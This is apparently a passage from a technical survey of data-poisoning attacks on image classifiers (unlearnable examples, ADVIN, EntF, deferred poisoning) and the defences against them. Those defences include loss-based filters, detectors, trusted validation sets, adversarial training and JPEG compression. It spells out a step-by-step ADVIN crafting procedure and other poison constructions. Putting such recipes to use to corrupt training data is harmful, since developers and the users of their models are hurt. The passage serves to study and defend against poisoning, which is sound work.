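A poison can be easy to fit even under adversarial training, which is supposed to make fitting harder. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 for 120 epochs on four versions of CIFAR-10 and measured robust training accuracy, the share of training images that the network classified correctly while under attack. It was about 70% on clean images, 80% on images with error-minimising noise, 60% on Fowl and colleagues' poisons, and above 95% on ADVIN, the consistently biased attack crafted with an adversarially trained network.

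A developer who watched only this number would conclude that training had gone unusually well. But the network correctly classified only 0.57% of test images under attack, compared with 51.71% after training on clean data.

A developer with a mixture of ADVIN and clean images might discard those with the highest loss during adversarial training. If the images' losses ranked in the mixture as the separate curves suggest, this filter would remove clean images first, and repeating it would increase the poisoned share. For example, if 10,000 of 50,000 images were ADVIN, ten rounds that each removed 2,500 clean images would raise the poisoned share from 20% to 40%.

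This is an inference, and the example is a worst case. Wang and colleagues trained a separate network on each dataset, so the curves don't show how one network would rank a mixture. They also measured accuracy under attack instead of the loss of individual images. ADVIN's budget was 32/255, four times the usual limit, which lets the poisoner use a much stronger pattern.

By the same reasoning, a high-loss filter might have the opposite effect on Fowl and colleagues' poisons and remove somewhat more of them than clean images, because the network fitted them less well than clean data in adversarial training. It would still be a poor filter. If the network failed on 40% of the poisons and 30% of the clean images, discarding every failure from an evenly mixed dataset would remove three clean images for every four poisons.

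In *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) mixed clean images with an equal number poisoned with error-minimising noise, trained a classifier on half of the mixture and tested it on the other half. Within a few epochs, accuracy on the poisoned test images was near 100%, while accuracy on the clean ones rose slowly. In such a mixture, the images with high losses early in training would be mostly clean.

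### Detectors that look for easy data

Yu and colleagues turned this difference in speed into a detector, which treats a picture as suspicious if a network classifies it correctly too soon. For a dataset with ten classes, the procedure is as follows:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Train a new classifier briefly on one half. Give it twenty possible answers: the ten original classes and a "clean" version of each.
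3. Test it on the other half. If it misclassifies a picture labelled "cat", move that picture to "clean cat".
4. Repeat with a new split until a round moves no more than 2% of the dataset.
5. Once during the process, train a ten-class network on the pictures still under suspicion, test it on those marked clean, and move back any it classifies correctly.

The pictures left in the original ten classes are the suspected poisons. The extra classes are meant to widen the gap. As "clean cat" gains pictures, the network learns to classify unaltered cats that way, so it makes more of the mistakes the procedure relies on. Without the extra classes, average accuracy on error-minimising noise fell from 94.3% to 85.3%.

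The table shows the results for error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10. The last two columns are recalculated from the published error rates. Under their stated definitions, those rates are inconsistent with the published accuracy, but they match it if one is the share of flagged images that are clean and the other is the share of kept images that are poisoned.

| Share poisoned | Images sorted correctly | Score for one verdict on every image | Poisons caught | Clean images flagged |
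|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.3% | 80% | 18% | Under 1% |
| 40% | 88.9% | 60% | 72% | Under 1% |
| 60% | 95.9% | 60% | 97% | 6% |
| 80% | 98.1% | 80% | Nearly 100% | 9% |

An accuracy of 83.3% is only 3.3 points better than declaring every image clean, which would have scored 80%. When poisons are a minority, the briefly trained network has seen too few of them to learn their pattern, so it misclassifies them along with the clean images. This doesn't happen on every dataset. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the same calculation gives about 94% of poisons caught when poisons make up 20% of the data.

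The filter failed against autoregressive noise. With 60% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it flagged only about 1% of the images. With 80% poisoned, it flagged about 95% of them, including most of the clean ones.

Yu and colleagues cleaned the flagged images with a diffusion model, a generative network that can remove noise, and then trained a model on the data. With 60% of the data poisoned, the trained model's average accuracy over five poisons was 91.78% with no defence and 92.17% with this treatment. With 80% poisoned, the treatment raised it from 87.47% to 90.61%. Cleaning every image gave only about 86% in both cases, so the filter helped mainly by keeping clean images out of a process that damages them.

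The tests left out consistently biased adversarial poisons, although Yu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks learn those quickly too. The tests also left out attackers who know about the filter. Such an attacker could try to make the perturbation as slow to learn as natural features. That might weaken the poison, since its advantage is being easier to learn than the picture, but only an experiment could show how much.

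Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) did test a biased attack in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*. Their two detectors each classify a whole dataset as poisoned or clean. The simpler one trains a linear model or a two-layer network, which is too small to learn much from real photographs, and flags the dataset if training accuracy exceeds 70%. The other adds a constant to every pixel, equal to half the full range of brightness, and trains a ResNet-18 on the shifted images. It then measures accuracy on unshifted images held back from the same dataset. The shift destroys much of the natural content, but the network can still learn from most poisons, so the detector again flags the dataset if accuracy exceeds 70%.

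The table gives the percentages that these tests measured on CIFAR-10, with a downward shift in the last column.

| Training images | Linear model | Two-layer network | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.53 | 57.33 | 49.08 |
| Error-minimising noise | 99.99 | 99.77 | 97.85 |
| Error-maximising noise | 80.48 | 98.52 | 99.96 |
| ADVIN | 53.37 | 98.94 | 86.25 |
| Autoregressive noise | 46.96 | 96.75 | 90.96 |
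| CP | 47.49 | 56.87 | 81.31 |
| CUDA | 97.89 | 80.40 | 13.62 |

The two-layer network easily detects ADVIN, which the linear model misses. The linear test is also unreliable for ordinary adversarial poisons. The linear model fitted 80.48% of the images with error-maximising noise here, which is above the alarm threshold, but the later MI-UE study measured 56.96% for adversarial poisons, which is below it. On CIFAR-100, the linear model fitted only 37.41% and missed the poison, while the two-layer network fitted 83.34%.

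Two existing poisons each get past one of the better tests. Both small networks fail to detect CP, which was designed for contrastive learning. CUDA, which alters images by convolution and exceeds the usual limits on perturbation size, passes the shift test. Neither poison passes both tests, and running the two-layer and shift tests together caught all 18 poisons that Zhu and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. They didn't design a poison to pass both, so an informed attacker might do better.

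The test raises few alarms unless much of the data is poisoned. With the downward shift, it caught all five diluted poisons (ADVIN was not among them) when 60% of the data was poisoned. At 20%, it caught only error-minimising noise, whose reading of 70.73% barely crossed the threshold.

The 70% threshold is also based on only three clean datasets. None caused a false alarm, but all three are hard for small networks. A clean dataset of simple images, such as handwritten digits, would presumably cause a false alarm in the two-layer test, so a developer needs some idea of how difficult the task should be. The test also failed to distinguish clean from poisoned data when training used the strong random transformations of contrastive learning. The two-layer network then fitted 27.41% of clean CIFAR-10 and 27.28% of the images with error-minimising noise. A developer can avoid this problem by leaving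 the transformations out of the test.

A verdict on a whole dataset is useful if the data come from several suppliers, because the developer can test each supplier's images separately and reject any batch that fails. It is of little use for a collection scraped from thousands of strangers.

Treating low loss as suspicious can also work poorly against other kinds of attack. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, that rule did worse than random selection on flipped labels and on one backdoor attack, and at most slightly better than random on the other two attacks. A developer therefore needs to know the kind of attack to decide whether to discard the examples with the highest loss or the lowest.

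Some newer filters don't use the victim's loss. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, start from the observation that a small set of poisons must push the model in a common direction to have any effect. Their filter uses fixed pretrained networks to search pairs of images and texts for phrases that recur across the data, and for examples whose image neighbours differ from their text neighbours. It then combines several rankings and chooses how much to remove without knowing what share of the data is poisoned.

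Across 19 attack configurations, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. Models trained on the filtered data had attack success rates of at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations. In a collection of a million pairs with 1,000 poisons, those averages would still mean discarding about 54,000 clean pairs to remove 984 poisons. Li and colleagues also report that the filter fails against some adaptive attacks and removes data even when there is no poison.

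These were targeted and backdoor attacks, in which a few poisons stand out against a mostly clean dataset. Looking for a shared direction suits consistent bias, but several of the measurements depend on the accompanying text, which perturbing the pixels does not change. A fully poisoned dataset would also have no clean majority to compare with.

### A trusted validation set

The simplest check for poisoning is to measure the trained model's accuracy on a small set of labelled images that the developer keeps from a source the poisoner could not reach. This check requires no assumptions about what poisons look like.

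For a fully poisoned CIFAR-10, the set can be very small. With 100 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 10% or 90% is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a ruined model from a good one. Detecting a small drop in accuracy takes more images. A drop from 90% to 88% equals two standard errors only when the set has about 900 images.

The validation images must come from a source other than the training data. Developers often hold back part of the training data for validation, but if the data is poisoned, the held-back images carry the same cue as the training images, so the model appears to generalise perfectly. Zhu and colleagues measured 99.99% accuracy on held-back images with error-minimising noise and 10.02% on clean images.

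Inspecting suspect images by eye cannot replace knowing where they came from. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies and gave each person 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of which were poisoned. The inspectors found 91.67% of the poisons that changed only the label. When the poison changed only the image, they missed more than 86%, close to the 90% that random guessing would miss. They also rejected 9.13% of the clean images.

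Some uses of the trusted set require it to be purer than others. One poisoned image among 100 can change a measured accuracy by at most one percentage point, so it hardly affects the alarm. But it can ruin a detector that learns from the set what clean data look like. Zeng and colleagues tested one such detector, which caught 99.95% of poisons when its 100 reference images were all clean but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned.

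Meta-Sift is a tool designed to extract a clean subset from suspect data. It searches for a split of the data where a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other. In its developers' tests, the subsets it selected were 100% clean under a wide range of attacks. However, it relies on poisoned examples being a minority, so it cannot find a clean subset when every image is altered.

Low accuracy on a trusted set can result from poisoning, a programming error, or a mismatch between the training and test images. Errors that mostly follow a single permutation of the classes would suggest consistent bias. Accuracy alone doesn't identify which training images are at fault. To find the source, the developer could leave out one supplier's images at a time, but each trial requires another training run.

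A developer can also limit the damage by using the clean set to decide when to stop training. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images with error-maximising noise at four different learning rates. At the usual rate, clean accuracy ended at 7.19%, but the highest value at any point in the four runs was 62.03%. For error-minimising noise, the figures were 10.09% and 40.80%. Without clean images, a developer could not have known when accuracy peaked, and even 62% is far below the accuracy from training on clean data.

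Accuracy is a much less reliable warning sign when the poisoned images are mixed with clean ones. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, CIFAR-10 models trained on data that was 60% poisoned still averaged 91.78% accuracy. A developer who had never trained on a fully clean version would have no reason to think that was low.

### Poisons that leave validation accuracy normal

A validation set does not reveal a targeted attack, because the attack leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) made a network misclassify one chosen picture by altering 0.1% of ImageNet's training images, changing each pixel by at most 8 levels.

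He, Tian and colleagues, in *Deferred Poisoning*, pursued a broader goal. Their poison is meant to leave accuracy on clean images intact while making the model fragile, so that small disturbances after deployment cause errors on many inputs. They look for perturbations and network parameters that solve

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta} \; \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) - \operatorname{tr}(H^\top H), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

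The first two terms keep the loss low on both the clean and the poisoned image. $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the poisoned image's pixels, and $\operatorname{tr}(H^\top H)$ is the sum of its squared entries. A large value means that the loss curves steeply around the image, so a small change to the image can raise the loss a great deal. Because of the minus sign, the procedure favors images with high curvature. Computing the full Hessian took about 8 seconds for CIFAR-10 images, so He and colleagues replaced it with a faster approximation that took 0.008 seconds.

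The attack came close to its goal on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with a budget of only 3/255. ResNet-18's accuracy was 72% with or without the poison, but with the poison, the smallest perturbation that one standard attack needed to fool the network fell from 0.28% of the image's size to 0.09%.

On CIFAR-10 the poison was less discreet.

| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 1/255 PGD attack | Accuracy with Gaussian noise |
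|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Clean | 89% | 71% | 80% |
| VGG16 | Poisoned | 75% | 21% | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 81% | 65% | 60% |
| ResNet-18 | Poisoned | 76% | 32% | 41% |

He and colleagues describe the clean and poisoned models' accuracies as almost the same, which doesn't fit VGG16's fall from 89% to 75%. Anyone who knew VGG16's normal accuracy could detect that drop with a trusted validation set. ResNet-18's 81% accuracy on clean data is also well below the 94% or 95% that other groups report, so a better training recipe might make the poison's effect easier or harder to see.

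High-loss screening would be unlikely to find the poisoned images either, because the method deliberately keeps their loss low. The poisoned model is measurably more fragile, though. Adding Gaussian noise to the validation images lowered the clean VGG16's accuracy by 9 points and the poisoned one's by 30. A developer who knows roughly how much accuracy a clean model loses could probably catch this poison before deployment by testing the model on slightly noisy copies of the trusted images.

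## Tests of adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to make the perturbations harmless by training the model on worst-case versions of the images. The developer keeps every image and doesn't try to detect which ones are poisoned. This suits a fully poisoned dataset, where a perfect filter would leave nothing to train on. But the defence has drawbacks even when no one has tampered with the data.

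### What the defence recovers

Tao and colleagues gave the poisoner and the defender the same budget of 8/255 and trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent. The "random noise" column shows training with random noise within the budget instead of an attack. Friendly adversarial training stops attacking an image soon after the network misclassifies it.

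| Training images | Standard training | Random noise | Adversarial training | Friendly adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 | 87.43 |
| P1 | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 | 86.05 |
| P2 | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 | 88.98 |
| P3 | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 | 84.39 |
| P4 | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 | 84.22 |
| P5 | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 | 87.78 |
| DeepConfuse | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 | 85.51 |

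P1, the consistently biased attack with separate noise for each image, lowered the standard victim's accuracy by 79 points and the adversarially trained victim's by 1 point. Random noise hardly helped as a defence, so adversarial training depends on finding the worst perturbation, not just on disturbing the images. Fowl and colleagues had a similar result with their class-targeted poisons. Accuracy was 7.25% with standard training and 83.01%, averaged over five runs, with adversarial training.

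As the first row of the table shows, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by 9 points, because the network doesn't use non-robust features that it would use in standard training. The drop is much larger on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on clean images falls from 76.13% to 47.91%, and they expect poisoned images to make the drop worse. Training also takes longer, because each update with a ten-step attack needs eleven gradient computations instead of one. Adversarial training is therefore a poor choice for a developer who has a thousand classes and no particular reason to suspect tampering.

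A smaller defence budget reduces accuracy less and may be enough. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, reproduced the class-targeted poisons at 8/255 and trained ResNet-18 on them with several defence budgets. A budget of 1/255 raised accuracy from 22.51% to 92.16%, which is 2.5 points below standard training on clean images. Against Zhu and colleagues' version of the adversarial poisons, however, a budget of 2/255 left accuracy at 22.48%. Fu and colleagues' copies did less damage under standard training than other groups' poisons, so their result at 1/255 is probably too optimistic. At 4/255, half the poisoner's budget, the two groups report almost the same accuracy, 88.02% and 88.14%.

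The defender also has to guess what kind of change the poisoner made. Tao and colleagues illustrated this with a two-class dataset in which each image has a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 picture. The digit predicts the class, and standard networks ignore the picture. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training that let every pixel change by up to 0.3, but accuracy still fell to about 50% when they swapped the digits at random. Tao and colleagues instead let the attack change the digit by any amount and the picture not at all. The resulting networks scored between 88.6% and 91.2% with random digits. However, Tao and colleagues knew which half of the image contained the shortcut, which a developer facing real poison would not.

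### How ADVIN is built

Wang and colleagues designed ADVIN to remain effective under adversarial training. They reasoned that earlier poisons failed because they were crafted with a model trained in the standard way. Perturbations made with such a model contain mostly non-robust features, which adversarial training teaches the victim model to ignore.

The tests used poisons made with a perturbation budget of 32/255 and 200 attack steps, which pushed each class toward the next one. Poisons crafted with a standard model hardly affected adversarial training, but those crafted with an adversarially trained model cut the victim model's robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%.

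Wang and colleagues compared five targeting rules, using this adversarially trained crafting model for each. Random targets, the least likely wrong class and the most confusing wrong class failed to poison adversarial training. Only the two consistent mappings lowered robust accuracy to between 30% and 35%, since the victim can learn a consistent robust pattern even while under attack.

The last part of the design deals with a mismatch. The crafting model in these tests had finished training on clean images, while the victim starts untrained and sees only poisoned ones. Full ADVIN therefore builds the noise alongside a new network:

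1. Start with an untrained crafting model and give every image a random perturbation within 32/255.
2. For each image of class $k$, run 60 steps of PGD to lower the crafting model's loss on class $k+1$.
3. Adversarially train the crafting model for 30 updates on the perturbed images, labelling each one $k+1$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the crafting model assigns at least 99% of the perturbed images to their target class.
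5. Release the perturbed images with their original labels.

The loop usually ends within five rounds, less than one pass through the data. Using the loop instead of a pre-trained crafting model lowered the victim's robust accuracy from 31.4% to 0.6%.

Wang and colleagues do not discuss how starting from an untrained network changes what the label mapping does. Steps 2 and 3 use only the target labels, and none of an untrained network's ten outputs is yet tied to a particular class, such as "deer". Renaming each output from $k+1$ back to $k$ therefore turns the procedure into one that lowers the loss on each image's correct label, like error-minimising noise. For full ADVIN, any one-to-one mapping should then work equally well on average, including one that leaves the labels unchanged.

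The published results fit this reading. Wang and colleagues tried four mappings in the full procedure, including swaps between similar classes and between dissimilar ones. Clean accuracy ranged from 54.92% to 63.69% and robust accuracy from 0.57% to 7.92%. These differences could be chance if each figure comes from one run. The victim's mistakes do not follow the mapping either. If the noise contained real features of the next class, the victim should label images of class $k+1$ as class $k$. In the published confusion matrix, it did this for 10.3% of test images, about what we would expect from errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. This isn't decisive, because those test images were under attack and the attack influences which wrong answer the network gives.

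The evidence that consistent bias can harm adversarial training comes from the pre-trained version, where robust accuracy was 30% to 35%. The near-zero figure probably results more from building the noise together with the network than from consistent bias. In another ablation that supports this, Wang and colleagues kept the loop but trained the crafting model in the standard way. Robust accuracy still fell by about 46 points and clean accuracy by about 16. Adversarial training of the crafting model added only 5 points to the first loss and 13 to the second. Robust features seem necessary when the crafting model is fixed, but much less so when it is trained along with the noise.

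### ADVIN and the size of the budgets

ADVIN removes almost all robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when adversarial training uses the usual budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy falls from 85.14% to 56.52%, still well above the 10% expected by chance.

The test favoured the poisoner, whose budget was four times the defender's. Wang and colleagues also varied the defender's budget while keeping the poisoner's at 32/255. The table gives their results in per cent. They always measured robust accuracy against a 20-step attack at 8/255.

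| Defender's budget | Clean accuracy, clean images | Clean accuracy, ADVIN | Robust accuracy, clean images | Robust accuracy, ADVIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 94.60 | 13.12 | – | – |
| 2/255 | 92.62 | 18.05 | 29.26 | 0 |
| 4/255 | 90.17 | 22.16 | 41.05 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 85.14 | 56.52 | 51.71 | 0.57 |
| 16/255 | 67.94 | 67.36 | 52.54 | 44.25 |
| 32/255 | 34.50 | 32.53 | 29.38 | 27.83 |

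When the defender trains with a budget of 16/255, double the usual budget but still only half the poisoner's, the poison barely lowers clean accuracy beyond the loss from adversarial training itself. It lowers robust accuracy by about 8 points. The larger budget thus removes most of the effect of ADVIN, which Wang and colleagues describe as irremovable.

That defender still ends up with a mediocre model. The best clean accuracy in the ADVIN column is 67.36%, 27 points below standard training on clean images. Someone protecting photographs might be satisfied with that, since the protection forces the scraper to use a training method that takes more computation and performs poorly on any data. But the protection also degrades the photographs, because it can change each pixel by 32 levels, an eighth of the full range. Wang and colleagues argue that the pictures keep their meaning at this budget,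 which is a weaker standard than the changes being imperceptible.

A large budget also makes other poisons more harmful. Error-minimising noise cut robust accuracy to 13.34% in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which used a default budget of 32/255. At 8/255, Tao and colleagues (2022) measured 50.74% robust accuracy with the same kind of noise, slightly above the 50.63% for clean data. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, error-minimising noise even reduced clean accuracy more than ADVIN did, to 58.54% compared with 63.88%.

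ADVIN transfers to other training methods, networks and datasets. With TRADES and MART, two other forms of adversarial training, robust accuracy was below 2%. A VGG-11 network did slightly better, with 67.34% clean and 4.97% robust accuracy. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy fell from 57.52% to 46.72%. On photographs of ten people from a face dataset, clean accuracy under adversarial training fell from 81.34% to 40.82%.

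These experiments do not include ADVIN at 8/255 against a defence of 8/255. Tao and colleagues' theorem does not cover a defence budget smaller than the poisoner's, so ADVIN's success against a defence of 8/255 does not contradict it.

### Robust error-minimising noise

Fu and colleagues set out to break adversarial training with smaller changes. Adversarial training defeats ordinary error-minimising noise by looking for nearby points where the loss is higher. Their robust version anticipates that search:

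$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta^u\|_\infty \le \rho_u} \; \max_{\|\delta^a\|_\infty \le \rho_a} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^u+\delta^a), y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta^u$ is the noise the poisoner adds, and $\delta^a$ is a simulated attack by the victim's training program. The poisoner looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after the worst simulated attack.

The poisoner's budget $\rho_u$ has to exceed the simulated budget $\rho_a$. Otherwise the simulated attack could choose $\delta^a = -\delta^u$, which cancels the noise and restores the original image. The worst-case loss could then not fall below the loss on the clean image, so the noise would achieve nothing. Fu and colleagues found that setting $\rho_a$ to half of $\rho_u$ gave the most consistent protection.

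The noise also has to still work after the random crops and flips that developers use in training, so Fu and colleagues averaged the loss over several random transformations at each step of the search. With a poison budget of 8/255 and a defence budget of 4/255, noise made with this averaging lowered accuracy to 48.16%, while noise made without it left accuracy at 89.41%, practically the same as for clean images.

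Under the same conditions, accuracy was 88.62% with ordinary error-minimising noise and 88.02% with class-targeted poisons. When Fu and colleagues doubled both budgets, to 16/255 for the poison and 8/255 for the defence, the robust noise reduced accuracy to 36.37%, compared with 84.79% for clean images. Accuracy was still 82.56% with class-targeted poisons, but ordinary error-minimising noise did more damage than before, reducing it to 64.71%. Since the ratio between the budgets had not changed, the ratio alone does not predict whether a poison will remain effective against adversarial training.

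DenseNet-121 was an exception. With poison at 8/255 and a defence of 4/255, it reached 81.48% accuracy on the robust noise and 83.27% on clean images. Fu and colleagues suspect that this network's weaker performance in adversarial training contributed to the result, but leave the question open.

Training the network that generates the robust noise for CIFAR-10 took 22.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about half an hour for the class-targeted poisons.

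### Harm at equal budgets

In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) presented an attack they call entangled features, or EntF. It challenged the view of many researchers that a poison can hardly harm adversarial training if the defender's budget is at least as large as the poisoner's.

EntF starts from an adversarially trained reference network. The attacker computes a centroid for each class by averaging the network's features for the images in that class. In the "push" version, the perturbation moves an image's features away from its own class's centroid, and in the "pull" version it moves them toward another class's centroid. The example settings in Wen and colleagues' published code use a budget of 4/255 to train the reference network and 8/255 for the poison.

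ADVIN and robust error-minimising noise add an easy cue that predicts the label, and the victim learns the cue. EntF instead blurs the differences between classes, so the images become less useful for learning. Adversarial training can teach a network to ignore a misleading cue, but it can't restore information that is hard for the network to extract. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with both budgets at 8/255, EntF reduced accuracy from 85.10% to 75.72%. This moderate loss is about four times the 2.4-point loss from adversarial poisons in the same comparison.

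EntF is weak against standard training, which reached 91.96% accuracy on the same images. Wen and colleagues suggest a hybrid attack to poison standard and adversarial training at once, because non-robust features matter for standard training and robust features for adversarial training.

Tao and colleagues' 2022 paper describes a "stability attack", which has a different goal. It is meant to make an adversarially trained model fragile at test time, whatever happens to its clean accuracy. The poisoner adds hypocritical noise, as in P2, but crafts it with a slightly robust model, adversarially trained for ten epochs at 2/255. That crafting budget did the most damage of the several that Tao and colleagues tried.

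The table shows the effect on four datasets with both budgets at 8/255. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack, a demanding combination of several attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, clean images | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Robust accuracy, clean images | Robust accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17 | 88.07 | 46.99 | 35.44 |
| SVHN | 93.95 | 96.06 | 50.50 | 35.43 |
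| CIFAR-100 | 56.15 | 62.22 | 24.30 | 18.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34 | 55.92 | 18.54 | 12.53 |

Clean accuracy rises in every row while robust accuracy falls. The noise strengthens non-robust features, which help on ordinary images but fail under attack. A developer who checked only clean accuracy on trusted images would think training had gone better than usual. To notice the problem, the developer would have to attack the model and know roughly what robust accuracy to expect.

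Pushing images toward wrong classes is much less effective at lowering robust accuracy. Fowl and colleagues' poisons lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than a point, to 46.13%, though they also lowered clean accuracy to 77.35%. The two-Gaussian model predicts this pattern.

A larger defence budget also works against stability attacks. With a budget of 14/255, adversarial training on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images gave a clean accuracy of 80.00% and a robust accuracy of 48.63%, slightly above the robust accuracy from training on clean images at 8/255. Tao and colleagues recommend a budget 1.5 to 1.75 times the poisoner's, but finding the right value takes repeated training runs, and the developer may not know the poisoner's budget.

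### When the defence holds

Zhu and colleagues compared ten poisons at 8/255 under several defence budgets. They did not include ADVIN. The table shows clean CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, for six of the poisons. SEM is a later relative of robust error-minimising noise. The last column, added here, shows the highest accuracy in each row.

| Training images | 8/255 | 6/255 | 4/255 | 2/255 | Standard training | Best |
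|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.10 | 87.54 | 89.77 | 91.95 | 94.45 | 94.45 |
| Adversarial poisons | 82.70 | 85.48 | 88.14 | 22.48 | 11.21 | 88.14 |
| Error-minimising noise | 84.57 | 85.42 | 84.29 | 52.81 | 24.17 | 85.42 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 85.99 | 81.91 | 39.45 | 30.64 | 22.94 | 85.99 |
| SEM | 85.99 | 86.82 | 29.77 | 19.41 | 14.78 | 86.82 |
| EntF | 75.72 | 76.84 | 77.95 | 81.38 | 91.96 | 91.96 |
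| MI-UE | 70.56 | 45.55 | 31.79 | 17.39 | 9.95 | 70.56 |

Adversarial training protects against adversarial poisons when its perturbation budget is at least half the poisoner's. In the tests by Tao, Zhu and their colleagues, when the budgets were equal, models trained on poisoned data were between 1 and 5 percentage points less accurate than models trained the same way on clean data. Against these attacks, adversarial training works about as well as its supporters say, and its usual drawbacks are the developer's main concern.

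Robust error-minimising noise and SEM shift the threshold. They still do great damage when the defender has half the poisoner's budget, but most of their effect disappears at three quarters. The change is abrupt for SEM, against which a defender gains 57 points by raising the budget from 4/255 to 6/255.

MI-UE has no such threshold in the tested range. Accuracy was 45.55% with a defence budget of 6/255 and 70.56% with 8/255. The second figure is 14.5 points below that of a model trained the same way on clean data, the largest loss of clean accuracy at equal budgets in any of these experiments.

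These results are consistent with Tao and colleagues' theorem, which says only that clean error can't exceed adversarial error on the poisoned data. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network typically misclassifies about half of new images under an 8/255 attack, even when trained on clean data. If adversarial error on the poisoned data is also around half, MI-UE's clean error of 29% is well below the limit.

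A developer who sees robust training accuracy far above what such tasks normally allow, as happened with ADVIN, should try a larger budget.

If the developer has to choose one setting without knowing the poison, 8/255 is the safest in Zhu and colleagues' table, with a lowest accuracy of 70.56%. The lowest accuracy at 6/255 is 45.55%, and it is lower still for smaller budgets. A developer with a small trusted validation set can do better by training at several budgets, including standard training, and keeping the model with the highest accuracy on the trusted images. As the last column shows, this strategy would reach at least 85% against every poison in the table except MI-UE. It would require five training runs, four of them slow.

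Adversarial training with budgets above 8/255 might recover more accuracy from MI-UE, but the gain would have to outweigh the accuracy that the defence itself loses as the budget grows. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adversarial training at 16/255 reached only 67.94% on clean images, which is less than the defence at 8/255 recovers from MI-UE.

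## Tests of methods that transform or purify the images

Besides changing how the network trains, a developer can try to destroy the perturbation by altering the images. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression works at least as well as adversarial training against class-targeted poisons and takes far less computation. Many other alterations barely help.

### General-purpose methods

Fowl and colleagues tried six common methods on class-targeted poisons with a budget of 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained on these poisons without a defence had a clean accuracy of 7.25%.

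| Method | What it does | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Adds noise within the poisoner's budget | 6.55% |
| Cutout | Blanks out part of each image | 8.11% |
| CutMix | Pastes a patch of one image into another | 10.09% |
| Gaussian smoothing | Blurs each image | 11.94% |
| Mixup | Blends two images and their labels | 15.86% |
| Differentially private training | Limits each example's influence on the network | 24.61% |

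These methods all failed, even though the poisoner had not prepared for any of them. Qin and colleagues got similar results with their own copies of the poisons, including 9.88% for Cutout and 15.46% for Mixup.

Cutout probably fails because the perturbation covers the whole image, so removing one square leaves most of it intact. Mixup blends the perturbations in the same proportions as the labels, so the blended perturbation still predicts the blended label.

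Differentially private training limits how much a model reveals about any one training example. It caps the length of each example's gradient (at 1.0 in this test) and adds random noise. This can help against a targeted attack, which relies on a few poisons having a lot of influence. In a class-targeted dataset, however, 5,000 pictures of cats all push the network the same way, so limiting each one leaves most of their combined effect intact. Fowl and colleagues note that this kind of training often lowers accuracy heavily by itself. They don't report its accuracy on clean images, so it is unclear how much of the 70-point shortfall comes from the poison.

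### Compression

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested simple compression against 12 availability poisons and restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73% on average, which challenged the belief that no practical defence existed. The methods are greyscale conversion, JPEG and bit-depth reduction, which allows fewer brightness levels per pixel. They need no clean data or pretrained model.

Greyscale conversion replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with a single brightness value, so it erases patterns that exist only in the differences between colours. JPEG compression divides an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, rewrites each block as a sum of smooth and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. At low quality settings, the rounding is coarse enough to remove most of the fine patterns.

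The most effective transformation depends on the poison. In Qin and colleagues' tests, greyscale conversion raised accuracy on error-minimising noise from 20.78% to 92.03%, but on class-targeted poisons only from 6.27% to 11.01%. JPEG compression raised accuracy on the class-targeted poisons to 84.08%. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* explains that some poisons consist mostly of smooth, low-frequency patterns and others of fine, high-frequency ones, depending on the model used to craft them.

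Blurring also weakens fine patterns, but it hardly helped, probably because a mild blur leaves a faint pattern behind, and a network can learn even a very faint pattern if it is consistent enough. JPEG compression, by contrast, rounds small values to zero.

### Adversarially chosen augmentation

UEraser, from the group behind the APBench benchmark, resembles adversarial training but searches among ordinary image transformations instead of small pixel changes. It makes several randomly transformed versions of each training image and trains the network on the one that currently gives the highest loss. The transformations are of three kinds: shuffled colour channels, cloud-like changes in brightness or contrast, and a standard collection of edits such as rotations.

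These edits can change a pixel by far more than 8 levels, so the defender doesn't have to stay within the poisoner's limit. The method needs no clean data, but it needs extra computation and long training. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) say in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* that it lengthens training on CIFAR-10 from 30 epochs to 200.

### Orthogonal projection

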